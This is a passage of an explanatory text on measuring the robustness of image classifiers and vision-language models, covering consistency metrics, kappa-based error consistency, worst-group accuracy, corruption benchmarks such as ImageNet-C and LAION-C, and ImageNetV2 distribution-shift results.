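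### What the two accuracies leave out

Accuracy fell ten points because 14% of images went from right to wrong and 4% went from wrong to right. In a set of 1,000 images, the same two accuracies could come from 100 new errors and no corrections, or from 200 new errors and 100 corrections. In the first case, blur probably made some images too hard to classify. In the second, the model changed its answer on 300 images, which suggests that many of its original answers were close calls.

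Pairing also makes the estimate of the drop more precise, because both versions of an image share whatever makes it easy or hard. For the counts in the table, the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from about 7.4 to 12.6 points. If the researchers had blurred 1,000 different photographs instead, the interval would run from about 6.9 to 13.1 points.

Even the five counts omit the model's confidence. Wei and colleagues give an example with two images and a system that acts only on predictions with at least 80% confidence. The model labels both originals correctly, image A with 90% confidence and image B with 60%, so the system acts only on A. After the alteration, the model labels one image correctly with 60% confidence and the other wrongly with 80%. The counts are one retained correctness and one harmful flip, whichever image is mislabeled. If the model mislabels A, the system now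 acts on a wrong label for A instead of a correct one. If it mislabels B, the system acts on that wrong label and stops acting on A, which the model still labels correctly.

Failures also tend to be concentrated in particular images, which an average over the whole test set conceals. For each of 44 classifiers, Wei and colleagues took the images it had labelled correctly and ranked them by its average confidence in the right label across 18 synthetic corruptions. They then looked at how it did on photographs of those images displayed on a screen. Under mild conditions, the 20% of images with the lowest average confidence contained 67% of the failures, compared with 58% when the images were ranked by confidence on the clean originals. When they gave each image the score of another image from the same class, the ranking predicted failures only slightly better than chance.

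### Output consistency and its baseline

Output consistency is the share of items on which a model gives the same answer to every version, whether right or wrong. In the table it is 760 + 30 = 790 images, or 79%. Measuring it doesn't require the correct answers, which saves the work of collecting them. The result depends on the number of classes. With only two classes, any two wrong answers to an image would match, so all 60 images with two errors would count as consistent and the figure would be 82%.

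An accurate model will also be fairly consistent, because each original and its altered copy share one right answer. If getting the original right made the model no more or less likely to get the blurred copy right, it would still be right on both 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time. Matching errors would add about 0.2 points if errors were spread evenly over the wrong labels. The observed 79% agreement is therefore only about seven points above the level expected by chance at these accuracies.

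The baseline, meaning the consistency expected if errors were independent, falls quickly as the number of versions grows. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, gave nine language models 24 versions of each question, which differed in wording, worked examples, the randomness of the model's output, or stray characters in the prompt. A model that is right 97% of the time on each version, with independent errors, would be right on all 24 only about 48% of the time (0.97²⁴). When the models labelled film reviews positive or negative, accuracy was 95–97% and output consistency was 81–94%, against baselines of 33–54%. Even at 81%, a model was much steadier than independent errors would make it, which a reader could miss without the baseline.

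Consistency scores are comparable only if they are based on the same number of versions of each input. If errors were independent, the model with 97% accuracy would get both versions right 94% of the time when there are two, and all six right 83% of the time when there are six. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports the same pattern in real models, with the share of questions that received a single consistent answer falling steadily with each added paraphrase.

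Beating the baseline is only a modest achievement, because the baseline treats every question as equally hard. If a model gets the same 97% of questions right every time and the same 3% wrong, its output consistency is 100%, whatever rule it uses. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the two extremes for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. One agent always solves the same 60% of tasks, while another has a 60% chance of solving each task. The paper's consistency metric distinguishes them by dividing the variation between runs by the maximum variation possible at 60% accuracy. The first agent is easier to manage because users can learn which tasks to give it.

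Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in output consistency, and suggest that researchers may need to measure robustness less. But two of the models they tested, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, differed by one point in accuracy on a set of yes/no reading questions and by 22 points in consistency (78% and 56%). The study also made only light changes to the prompt, which would leave most shortcuts intact. A model that relied on a cue in the question could be both accurate and consistent across all 24 versions.

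### Error consistency: comparing a model with a person

Suppose now that the second column of the table holds a person's answers to the original photographs, instead of the model's answers to the blurred ones. The model is right on 90% and the person on 80%. Error consistency is how far two observers err on the same items, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it for comparing image classifiers with people, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

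κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The two observers agree on an item here if both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong labels differ. The observed agreement is (760 + 60) ÷ 1,000 = 0.82. Two independent observers with these accuracies would agree 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.82 − 0.74) ÷ (1 − 0.74), or about 0.31. A kappa of 0 means the observers share no more errors than chance would produce, and 1 means they err on exactly the same items.

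In this example kappa could not have reached 1, because the person made 100 more errors than the model. The highest possible agreement is 0.90, which gives a kappa of about 0.62. Klein, Meyen and colleagues show in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) that this ceiling distorts many published comparisons. People usually have similar accuracies, so kappa between two people can be high, but kappa between a person and a model with much higher or lower accuracy must be low. Kappa is 0 if exactly one observer is perfect, however well the other does, and undefined if both are.

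Klein and colleagues also give kappa a more intuitive meaning, in which one observer copies the other's result, right or wrong, on some share of the items and answers independently on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, kappa is the copied share. If they are not, the share depends on who copies whom. The kappa of 0.31 in the example would arise if the model copied the person on 25% of images, or if the person copied the model on 44%.

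The estimate is also noisy. With 1,000 images, the 95% confidence interval in the example is roughly 0.23 to 0.38. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials for each observer, with accuracies around 75% and no higher than 90%. They reanalysed a comparison of 52 models with people on distorted photographs. People still agreed more with one another than with the models, but models next to each other in the ranking had overlapping confidence intervals, so much of the ranking was uncertain.

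Two observers can also find the same images hard but make different mistakes on them. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds misclassification agreement, which is how often two observers choose the same label when both are wrong. In the example it is 30 out of 60, or 50%, compared with the 11% expected from random choice among the nine wrong labels. Xu and colleagues found that when the contrast of photographs was strongly reduced, people and models often failed on the same images but gave them different labels. The study excluded distortions so strong that people did no better than chance, because shared errors on such images give no evidence of how either observer recognises objects.

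Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann tested people and the image network ResNet-50 on photographs that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. They reported a kappa of 0.331 between people and 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. They take a kappa near zero as evidence that two observers use different strategies. This seems right when errors come from the strategy, but two people with the same strategy could have a low kappa if most of their errors were random lapses of attention. A high kappa does not establish a shared strategy either, since different methods can produce identical answers, as two sorting algorithms do.

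Error consistency is thus evidence about whether a model works as people do, which is a separate question from whether it has the capacity.

### Worst-group accuracy

An average can also hide failure on a rare kind of input. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 photographs of cows and camels, nearly all of them on their usual backgrounds, and a classifier gets these results:

| Group | Photographs | Right | Accuracy |
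|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 470 | 98.9% |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 466 | 98.1% |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 15 | 60% |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 10 | 40% |

The overall accuracy is 96.1%, but the worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, is 40%. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) also form groups by combining each label with each value of a feature the model might use as a shortcut. They pasted waterbirds and landbirds onto photographs of water and land, with most birds on the matching background. A network trained on these pictures scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. It had labelled every training picture correctly, so the failure appeared only on new pictures.

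Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to this weakness. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 vision-language models, which label an image by comparing it with written descriptions. One benchmark, UrbanCars, tests whether a model can identify the type of car in composite pictures, where both the background and a second object can suggest the wrong answer. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83.0% and 85.0% had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%. The task has only two answers, so a model guessing at random would score about 50%. The much lower score of 31.2% suggests that something in the pictures was steering the model towards the wrong label.

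A group score that is low but still above chance has more possible explanations. For instance, cows on sand might have been photographed from further away. Scores on small groups are also noisy. With 25 photographs, the confidence interval around a score of 40% extends about 19 points either way. The lowest of several noisy scores also tends to be too low. If a model were 90% accurate on each of four groups of 25, its worst group would score about 84% on average. Researchers can only form groups from features they have recorded, so they must already suspect the cue.

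### Centred accuracy and favourite answers

Altered inputs can push a model towards one favourite answer. Its accuracy then falls even if its internal scores still distinguish the items. Suppose a language model answers four altered questions and gives these scores to "yes" and "no":

| Correct answer | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" | "Yes" after centring | "No" after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
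| yes | 8 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| yes | 7 | 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| no | 6 | 5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| no | 5 | 4 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

"Yes" always has the higher score, so the model answers "yes" four times and gets 50%. Yet the gap between the scores is larger when "yes" is correct. Centred accuracy subtracts each answer's average score over all the items (6.5 for "yes" and 4.5 for "no"), then picks the answer with the higher remaining score. This makes all four answers correct. Calculating the averages doesn't require knowing which answers are correct.

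Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that the correction could be large. When nouns were removed from MNLI items, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of them, compared with 52% of the originals. Its R was 22% from raw accuracy and 49% from centred accuracy. But centring made the drop slightly larger for two of the four open models they tested on a harder set of sentence pairs.

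In the terms used earlier, raw accuracy measures performance, and centred accuracy is a better guide to competence because it removes the model's overall preference for one answer, which can hide what the model distinguishes. A user who asks a single question still gets the raw answer. Centring also requires access to the model's scores, which some companies don't provide. It can mislead when one answer is correct more often, because it then removes a justified preference.

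### What the metrics can say about capacity

The metrics are easiest to compare on rules whose workings are known. The earlier test set has 500 cows and 500 camels, 95% of them on their usual background. The meaning-preserving edit moves each animal to the other background. The meaning-changing edit replaces each animal with the other species and keeps the background. Moving the animals doesn't affect the shape rule, which still mislabels 5% of them. The coat rule labels animals with patches "cow" and plain ones "camel", and correctly labels 95% of the animals in each group.

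| Metric | Shape rule | Grass rule | Always "cow" | Coat rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 95% | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| Accuracy after moving the animal | 95% | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| Retained share R | 100% | −100% | undefined | 100% |
| Output consistency after moving the animal | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Worst-group accuracy on the originals | 95% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Right both before and after replacing the animal | about 90% | 0% | 0% | about 90% |

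The rule that always outputs "cow" has no accuracy drop, a relative accuracy of 100% and perfect output consistency. These scores are therefore evidence of a capacity only if the classifier also has high accuracy and tends to change its answer when the meaning changes. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests models that rate how well a caption fits an image. It measures both how much the rating changes when the caption is paraphrased and how often the original caption outscores one with the wrong object, colour or number. A model that gave every caption the same rating would score perfectly on the paraphrases but would never rate the right caption above the wrong one.

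Neither alteration separates an animal's coat from its species, so the coat rule matches the shape rule on every row, and no metric computed on these photographs could distinguish the two rules.

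## Corrupted images and the problem of finding unfamiliar ones

A slightly blurred photograph of a cow still shows a cow, so mild blur is a meaning-preserving change. Researchers can apply it by computer to any photograph they already have. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, turned this into a standard test called ImageNet-C. They took ImageNet's validation photographs, on which researchers usually report accuracy, and applied 15 types of corruption in four groups:

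- Noise: Gaussian noise (as in dim light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (scattered wrong pixels).
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each type of corruption has five severities, from barely visible damage to nearly unrecognisable images, which makes 75 versions of the test set. The details vary from picture to picture, so no two photographs have the same fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 corruptions, because the benchmark should measure how well a network classifies images with kinds of damage it was not trained on. They supply four other corruptions, including speckle noise and spatter, for developers to tune on.

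### Mean corruption error

The main score compares a network with AlexNet, an image network from 2012. For each type of corruption:

corruption error = 100 × (sum of the network's error rates at the five severities) ÷ (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same severities)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the 15 types. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

The division adjusts for some corruptions being much harder than others. Averaged over the five severities, AlexNet mislabels 92.3% of pictures with impulse noise but 56.5% of those with altered brightness. The later network ResNet-50 mislabels about 71% under Gaussian noise and 32% under altered brightness. Its corruption errors are 80 for Gaussian noise and 57 for brightness, so it improves on AlexNet more for brightness.

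Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any baseline would do. Xu and colleagues object that the scale then reflects the peculiarities of one network. If AlexNet were unusually bad at handling noise, for example, every later network would look good at it. Xu and colleagues instead measure a distortion's difficulty by how far it lowers people's accuracy, in units of how much accuracy varies on undistorted pictures. In the data they used, people did better than chance in 54 of 65 combinations of distortion and strength, so a network's failure on the other 11 would not count against it.

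A second score, the relative mCE, replaces each error rate with its rise above the error rate on clean pictures:

relative corruption error = 100 × (sum of the network's five rises in error) ÷ (sum of AlexNet's five rises in error)

| Network | Error on clean pictures | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 |
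| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2 | 80.1 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, error on clean images nearly halved and mean corruption error (mCE) fell by about a quarter, but relative mCE got slightly worse. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed over those years, and that supposedly superhuman classifiers were "decidedly subhuman".

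The first conclusion depends on the metric. The reported error rates imply that AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5% on clean images to about 21% on corrupted ones, and ResNet-50's from 76.1% to about 39%. The drops are similar, at roughly 35 and 37 points, but the retained share, R, rose from about 37% to 51% because ResNet-50 started with higher accuracy. The relative mCE is based on the drop in accuracy, so it favors weak models.

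The newer networks in the lower half of the table improved on both scores. DenseNet-121 made more errors than ResNet-50 on clean pictures but fewer on corrupted ones, so the gain did not come only from better accuracy on clean pictures.

Artificial corruptions are also useful only if they are related to real damage. Wei and colleagues tested this with existing photographs of printed images, as well as the photographs of screens described earlier. Under mild conditions, the 20% of images on which classifiers were least confident after synthetic corruption contained 45% of the failures on prints. The 20% with the lowest confidence on the clean originals contained 36%. The synthetic corruptions therefore add some information about real photographs, but more than half of the failures were on images outside the 20% they identified.

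### Training on one distortion

An earlier experiment shows why it matters whether a network has trained on the test corruptions. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) collected 82,880 judgements from people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 classes, and compared them with the classifications of three networks trained on ordinary photographs. The networks were about as accurate as people when only the colours changed, but less accurate on the other distortions. Under strong noise, one network classified almost every picture as a bottle.

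They then trained copies of ResNet-50 from scratch, each on a single distortion. Every copy beat people on its own distortion, usually by a wide margin, but rarely did well on the others. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel. The two look much alike to a person, yet a network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other.

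Training on more kinds of distortion did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two further networks on eight distortions each, leaving out one of the two kinds of noise. The networks' accuracy on the missing noise was between 11% and 14%. Guessing would give about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

The pictures with uniform noise were also grey and low in contrast, which might explain part of the first failure. It does not explain the second, because the networks trained on eight distortions had grey and low-contrast pictures in their training data. The comparison with people is weaker than it looks because Geirhos and colleagues had no human data for salt-and-pepper noise and relied on informal comparisons.

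The result depended partly on the training method. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) took a ResNet-50 already trained on clean photographs and trained it further, with Gaussian noise added to half the pictures. After they tuned the strength of the noise, the network also improved on corruptions it had not been trained on. They point out that the 2018 experiment used far stronger noise.

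More training data also helped. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) describes a 2021 comparison of 52 networks with people on 17 sets of unusual images. Networks trained on at least 14 million images came close to human robustness, and two beat people on the overall score. None came close to people on low-pass filtering, a form of blur.

One conclusion from 2018 still holds. A network can beat people on one kind of noise without a general ability to recognize noisy images, so a high score is evidence of that ability only if the corruption is unfamiliar to the network.

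### Why web-scale training weakens ImageNet-C

Networks trained only on ImageNet learned from fairly clean photographs, with little that resembled ImageNet-C. Many newer models learn from hundreds of millions of pictures from the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched one such collection, LAION-400M, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms, and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and compression.

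A web-trained model may therefore do well on ImageNet-C either because it can handle new kinds of corruption or because its training data included these kinds. This differs from contamination in the strict sense, since the test photographs need not be in the training data, but it weakens the evidence in a similar way. As in the Bayesian example, passing a test with a familiar alteration is almost no evidence of a capacity.

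Li and colleagues responded with a new benchmark, also called LAION-C, whose distortions are so artificial that they should be rare even on the web:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the picture with a piece of another photograph of similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts strips of the picture sideways and misaligns its colour channels.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short strokes that roughly follow its contours.
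- Geometric shapes covers it with 150 to 1,000 circles, squares, stars and other figures.
- Stickers scatters 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs over it.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

Each distortion has five intensities, the strongest of which is meant to reduce the accuracy of either people or a standard vision model to chance. There are 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, with 273 photographs in each. Applying every distortion at every intensity gives about 131,000 distorted pictures.

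### Are the new pictures unfamiliar but solvable?

Li and colleagues give two further kinds of evidence that LAION-C is less familiar to models than ImageNet-C. One is that models classify its images less accurately, even when both benchmarks use the same 16 classes. This is weak evidence by itself, because an image can also be hard to classify when the corruption leaves little of the original.

The other evidence is the Fréchet inception distance between collections of images. A network converts each picture into a list of numbers, called features, and the measure compares the averages and spreads of these features in two collections. The distance from the web collection LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C, which supports the claim that LAION-C's pictures are less familiar overall. Photo mosaics and deliberately glitched pictures do circulate online, however, so the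 training data may still contain close matches, and the unfamiliarity of a distortion is a matter of degree.

An unfamiliar picture is a fair test only if it still contains enough information to classify it. Li and colleagues checked this by further training a large vision transformer (a network that divides a picture into patches and learns how they relate) on more than 336,000 other photographs with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics, from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. At the highest intensity of vertical lines, it rose from 19.4% to 90.0%.

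Most of the pictures therefore still contain something that predicts the right label, though it need not be the object. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network probably used features people consider spurious. If stickers completely hid a boat, for example, a network could still infer the label from the visible water. The check shows that a network could learn to pass the test, but not that the pictures always show enough of the object to recognise it.

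### How people and models compare

To compare models with people, Li and colleagues tested 19 students in a darkened laboratory. Each student labelled 600 pictures, for 11,400 trials in all. Each picture stayed on screen for 2.5 seconds, and the student then had two seconds to choose a class. The practice pictures had different distortions, so the students could not learn the test distortions in advance. The researchers also tested 58 vision models, plus GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a sample of the pictures.

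The table gives accuracy averaged over the five intensities. EVA-G is the vision model with the highest overall score.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
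| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |
| All six | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or beat the best people. The model EVA02-L came within about half a point of the best person on glitched pictures and did slightly better on vertical lines. GPT-4o scored 54.1% overall and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%, both above the average person.

EVA-G's overall lead comes entirely from the last three distortions. On the first three, which break up the whole picture, it averages 57.7%, compared with 55.1% for the average person and 64.0% for the best person. The human figures are less precise than the models'. Each student saw only two distortions, so the "best person" is the best of about six, judged on 300 pictures. The best human scores might have been higher with more observers or more viewing time.

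Models could be about as accurate as people and still make different errors. Error consistency between models and people, measured by kappa, ranged from 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues infer that models have improved without becoming more like people. This is plausible, but the range is hard to interpret. Only one person saw each picture, so kappa between people cannot be calculated for comparison. Differences in accuracy also limit kappa, which could not exceed about 0.60 between EVA-G (67.5% accurate) and people (47.0%). However, combining weak and strong distortions tends to raise kappa, because both models and people do worse on the strong ones.

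Xu and colleagues made the missing comparison on a different set of distorted photographs. People agreed with one another about which pictures were hard more than they agreed with any model. Vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together, resembled people most consistently. Convolutional networks resembled people more than vision transformers did under mild distortion but less under strong distortion, a reversal that a single kappa for all distortion strengths would hide.

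### Is success by an unhuman strategy a general capacity?

A classifier can have a capacity even if its method is unlike a human's, as long as the method works across the stated range of pictures. By that standard, whether it has the capacity depends on the distortion.

The luminance checkerboard is a favorable case for the models. Li and colleagues suggest that vision transformers do well on it because they can take information from the light and dark squares separately. People seem to be worse at this. Such a method would still use the object's own appearance, and there is no obvious reason it would work for dogs but not chairs. If this explanation is right, the models have a real capacity that most people lack.

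Stickers are a worse case because at the highest intensity they cover about 92% of the object on average, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models use the background that remains visible. A model that labels a picture "boat" because of the water is using a shortcut, even if its score is high. LAION-C's photographs keep their original backgrounds, so its results don't show how much of the success comes from this shortcut. An experimenter could find out by moving the objects to misleading backgrounds before adding the stickers.

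Comparing stickers with geometric shapes is also useful, because the two hide similar proportions of the object. BEiT-v2-L, another vision transformer, correctly labelled 43.8% of the pictures with stickers, more than the best person did. With geometric shapes it got 11.8% right, while the average person got 34.3% and guessing would give about 6%. Its success with stickers therefore does not come from a general ability to recognise partly hidden objects. EVA-G did well on both, so there is stronger evidence that it has this ability.

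Training can also make a distortion familiar without including any examples of it. Li and colleagues suggest that some models cope with hidden objects because of masked image modelling, a training method that hides patches of a picture and makes the network fill them in. A network trained this way has practised with missing patches, even if it has never seen a sticker covering part of an object. The skill can still count, since people learn theirs too, but researchers should judge how unfamiliar a distortion is against the training method as well as the training pictures.

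LAION-C will also become less useful if developers train on it. The pictures are public, and the retraining experiment shows how much a model can improve by training on the same six distortions.

### Corruptions and current vision-language models

Many current models take a picture and a written question and produce a written answer. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 such models, all openly available and with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They applied 42 alterations at three severities each and seven without severity levels, such as turning the picture upside down, for 133 settings in total. The questions came from two multiple-choice benchmarks: MMBench, which mostly tests perception, and MMMU-Pro, which tests reasoning in academic subjects.

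How bad an image looked was a poor predictor of how much it lowered the models' scores. Across the nine models in the main comparison, a strong reduction in brightness lowered MMBench scores by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while mild frosted-glass blur lowered them by 8.1. For several models, scores fell less when this blur was stronger. Strong upsampling, a resizing operation that creates new pixels by interpolation, lowered scores the most, by 26 to 34 points. Severe JPEG compression had almost no effect on the Qwen and InternVL models.

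Saxena and colleagues describe the models as "semantically strong but spatially fragile". Vision transformers divide a picture into small patches, and they suggest that resizing and warping disturb these patches, while changes in brightness leave their structure intact. They did not test this explanation directly.

Some of the alterations can change which answer is correct. Inverting the colours, which lowered scores on MMBench by 10.1 points, changes the answer to "what colour is the car?" Mirroring the picture from left to right, which lowered scores by 6.9 points, can change the answer to a question about what is on the left. Saxena and colleagues kept the original answers, so some of the "errors" may have been correct descriptions of the altered picture.

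They also asked the questions with no picture at all. This matters because a model that ignores the picture will seem perfectly robust to damage to it. Their relative corruption error divides the accuracy drop by the benefit of having the picture:

relative corruption error = 100 × (clean accuracy − altered accuracy) ÷ (clean accuracy − accuracy without the picture)

This is 100 minus the retained share R, with c set to the accuracy without a picture instead of the accuracy of guessing. The choice of baseline can make a large difference. The smallest Qwen model scored 31.5% on MMMU-Pro with clean pictures and 24.4% without any, although guessing among ten answers would give 10%. Corruption raised its score slightly on average, but this is weak evidence about its visual ability because it gained so little from the pictures. On MMBench, pictures raised the average model's accuracy by 46.7 points,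 and strong upsampling removed 65.6% of that gain.

Larger and newer models can also lose accuracy on corrupted inputs. In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 273 questions that came with pictures or video, sound and text. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.2% on the clean versions and 73.6% under heavy visual noise. Defocus blur lowered its score by less than half a point, and low resolution did not lower it at all. Reviewers had removed the corrupted pictures and sounds that people could not interpret, so the loss under noise was probably not due to a lack of visible information. The small effect of blur is harder to interpret, because the model could still use the sound and the text.

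These results do not fit well with the idea that models mainly have trouble with spatial damage, since noise hurt Gemini far more than low resolution did. The effect of noise also depends on its strength. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports that moderate Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of up to 0.10, did not measurably reduce the accuracy of the model GLM-5.3 on MMMU-Pro. At 0.25, accuracy fell by 5.6 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 10.6). As with the smaller models, a stable score on MMMU-Pro is weak evidence about vision unless the model scores much worse without the pictures.

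Answering a question about a damaged picture is also different from identifying the damage. *DistortBench* (2026) tests whether models can name the distortion in a picture. GPT-5.4 was right 51.6% of the time, the best of 18 models 61.9%, and the majority vote of a group of people 65.7%. People can recognise a cow through a distortion they could not name, so a low score on this task is not evidence against a model's ability to recognise objects.

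## Newly collected data, effective robustness and shortcuts that survive the shift

Corrupting a photograph changes the picture quality but leaves the animal, pose and scene the same. A classifier in use has to label new photographs, which differ from the old ones in many ways at once. Researchers call a change from one source of data to another a distribution shift. The shift is natural if the new images are unmodified, and synthetic if somebody made them by altering existing ones.

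### A second test set for ImageNet

The mildest natural shifts arise when researchers collect new data and try to match the original data as closely as possible. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by repeating the steps that had produced the old one. They took candidate photographs from Flickr that were uploaded at around the same time as ImageNet's. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to look at grids of 48 pictures and select those that showed a given class. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency.

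The grids also contained some of ImageNet's own photographs, so Recht and colleagues could estimate how often workers selected those. For each of the 1,000 classes, they drew ten new pictures with a similar spread of selection frequencies. The resulting set of 10,000 photographs is known as ImageNetV2. Every model they tested did worse on it:

| Model | Original test set | ImageNetV2 | Drop in points |
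|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors (an older method without a neural network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Chance cannot explain drops of this size, because the sampling error with 10,000 photographs is only about one point either way. Overfitting to the test set was a likelier explanation. Researchers had spent almost a decade choosing models by their scores on the same photographs, and may have kept design choices that suited only those photographs. A benchmark can lose its value this way even if no test item enters the training data.

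If overfitting had caused the drop, later models should have lost more, because their designers had had longer to tune them on the old photographs. In fact the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the later models lost slightly less. A straight line fits the results well:

accuracy on ImageNetV2 = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

Each point gained on the old photographs therefore brought slightly more than a point on the new ones. Recht and colleagues also built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of very small pictures, and there the slope was 1.69. They concede that this does not rule out every kind of overfitting. The ranking would look the same if tuning had inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

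Their preferred explanation is that the new photographs are slightly harder. To test how much the selection of pictures matters, they drew two more test sets with higher selection frequencies from the same candidates. All three sets contain correctly labelled pictures.

| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to ImageNet (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
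| Selected by at least 70% of workers | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Most often selected in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of pictures thus changed accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the range among all the post-AlexNet convolutional networks tested. But selection frequency does not fully explain the original drop. ImageNet's pictures had an average frequency of 0.71, slightly lower than ImageNetV2's, yet the models classified them more accurately. Noise in the estimates may be part of the reason. With about ten workers per picture, some ambiguous pictures will reach a high frequency by luck, so a test set chosen by these estimates will be harder than one would expect from its average frequency.

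The new photographs do not seem to be harder for people. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on both sets. The drop therefore counts against the models, but only slightly. ResNet-152's retained share, R, is still about 86%, so most of its ability to tell 1,000 classes apart carried over to photographs that nobody had tuned it on.

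### Accuracy on the line

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how a line could arise, without claiming that it is the true explanation. Each picture has a difficulty, τ, and each classifier has a skill, s. The classifier labels the picture correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts 0 to 50% and 1 to 84%. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then:

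accuracy = Φ((s − μ) ÷ √(σ² + 1))

Applying the inverse of Φ to both sides (the probit transform) turns accuracy into a linear function of skill. Transformed accuracy on a second test set is also linear in the same skill, so the two transformed accuracies are linearly related. If the new pictures are harder on average but equally varied, every classifier's accuracy falls by the same amount on the probit scale.

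This is close to what happened. On the probit scale, AlexNet's accuracy fell by 0.31 and PNASNet's by 0.36. PNASNet lost fewer percentage points because a given drop on this scale corresponds to fewer points at high accuracies than near 50%. Its smaller percentage-point drop therefore doesn't show that the newer network was more robust.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern elsewhere, using more than 3,000 models, from modern networks to older methods such as random forests. They trained the models on one source of data, tested them on that source and on another, and plotted one accuracy against the other on the probit scale. For ImageNet and ImageNetV2, a straight line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models. For satellite images, where the new pictures came from later years, it accounted for 98.4% among 162 models. Other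 researchers had found similar lines for a remade question-answering benchmark.

Training a model for longer, or on a larger share of the training data, only moved it along the line. Miller and colleagues inferred that improving ordinary accuracy reliably improves accuracy on shifted data, but they left open whether this is the best way to improve it.

One exception was Camelyon17, a benchmark in which models judge whether a patch of breast-cancer tissue contains a tumour. Its shifted test set comes from a hospital that supplied no training pictures. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. Hospitals differ in how they stain and photograph tissue, and a model's accuracy on familiar hospitals doesn't show whether it relies on those differences. The relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy was also much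 looser for some corruptions, such as Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 pictures.

### Effective robustness

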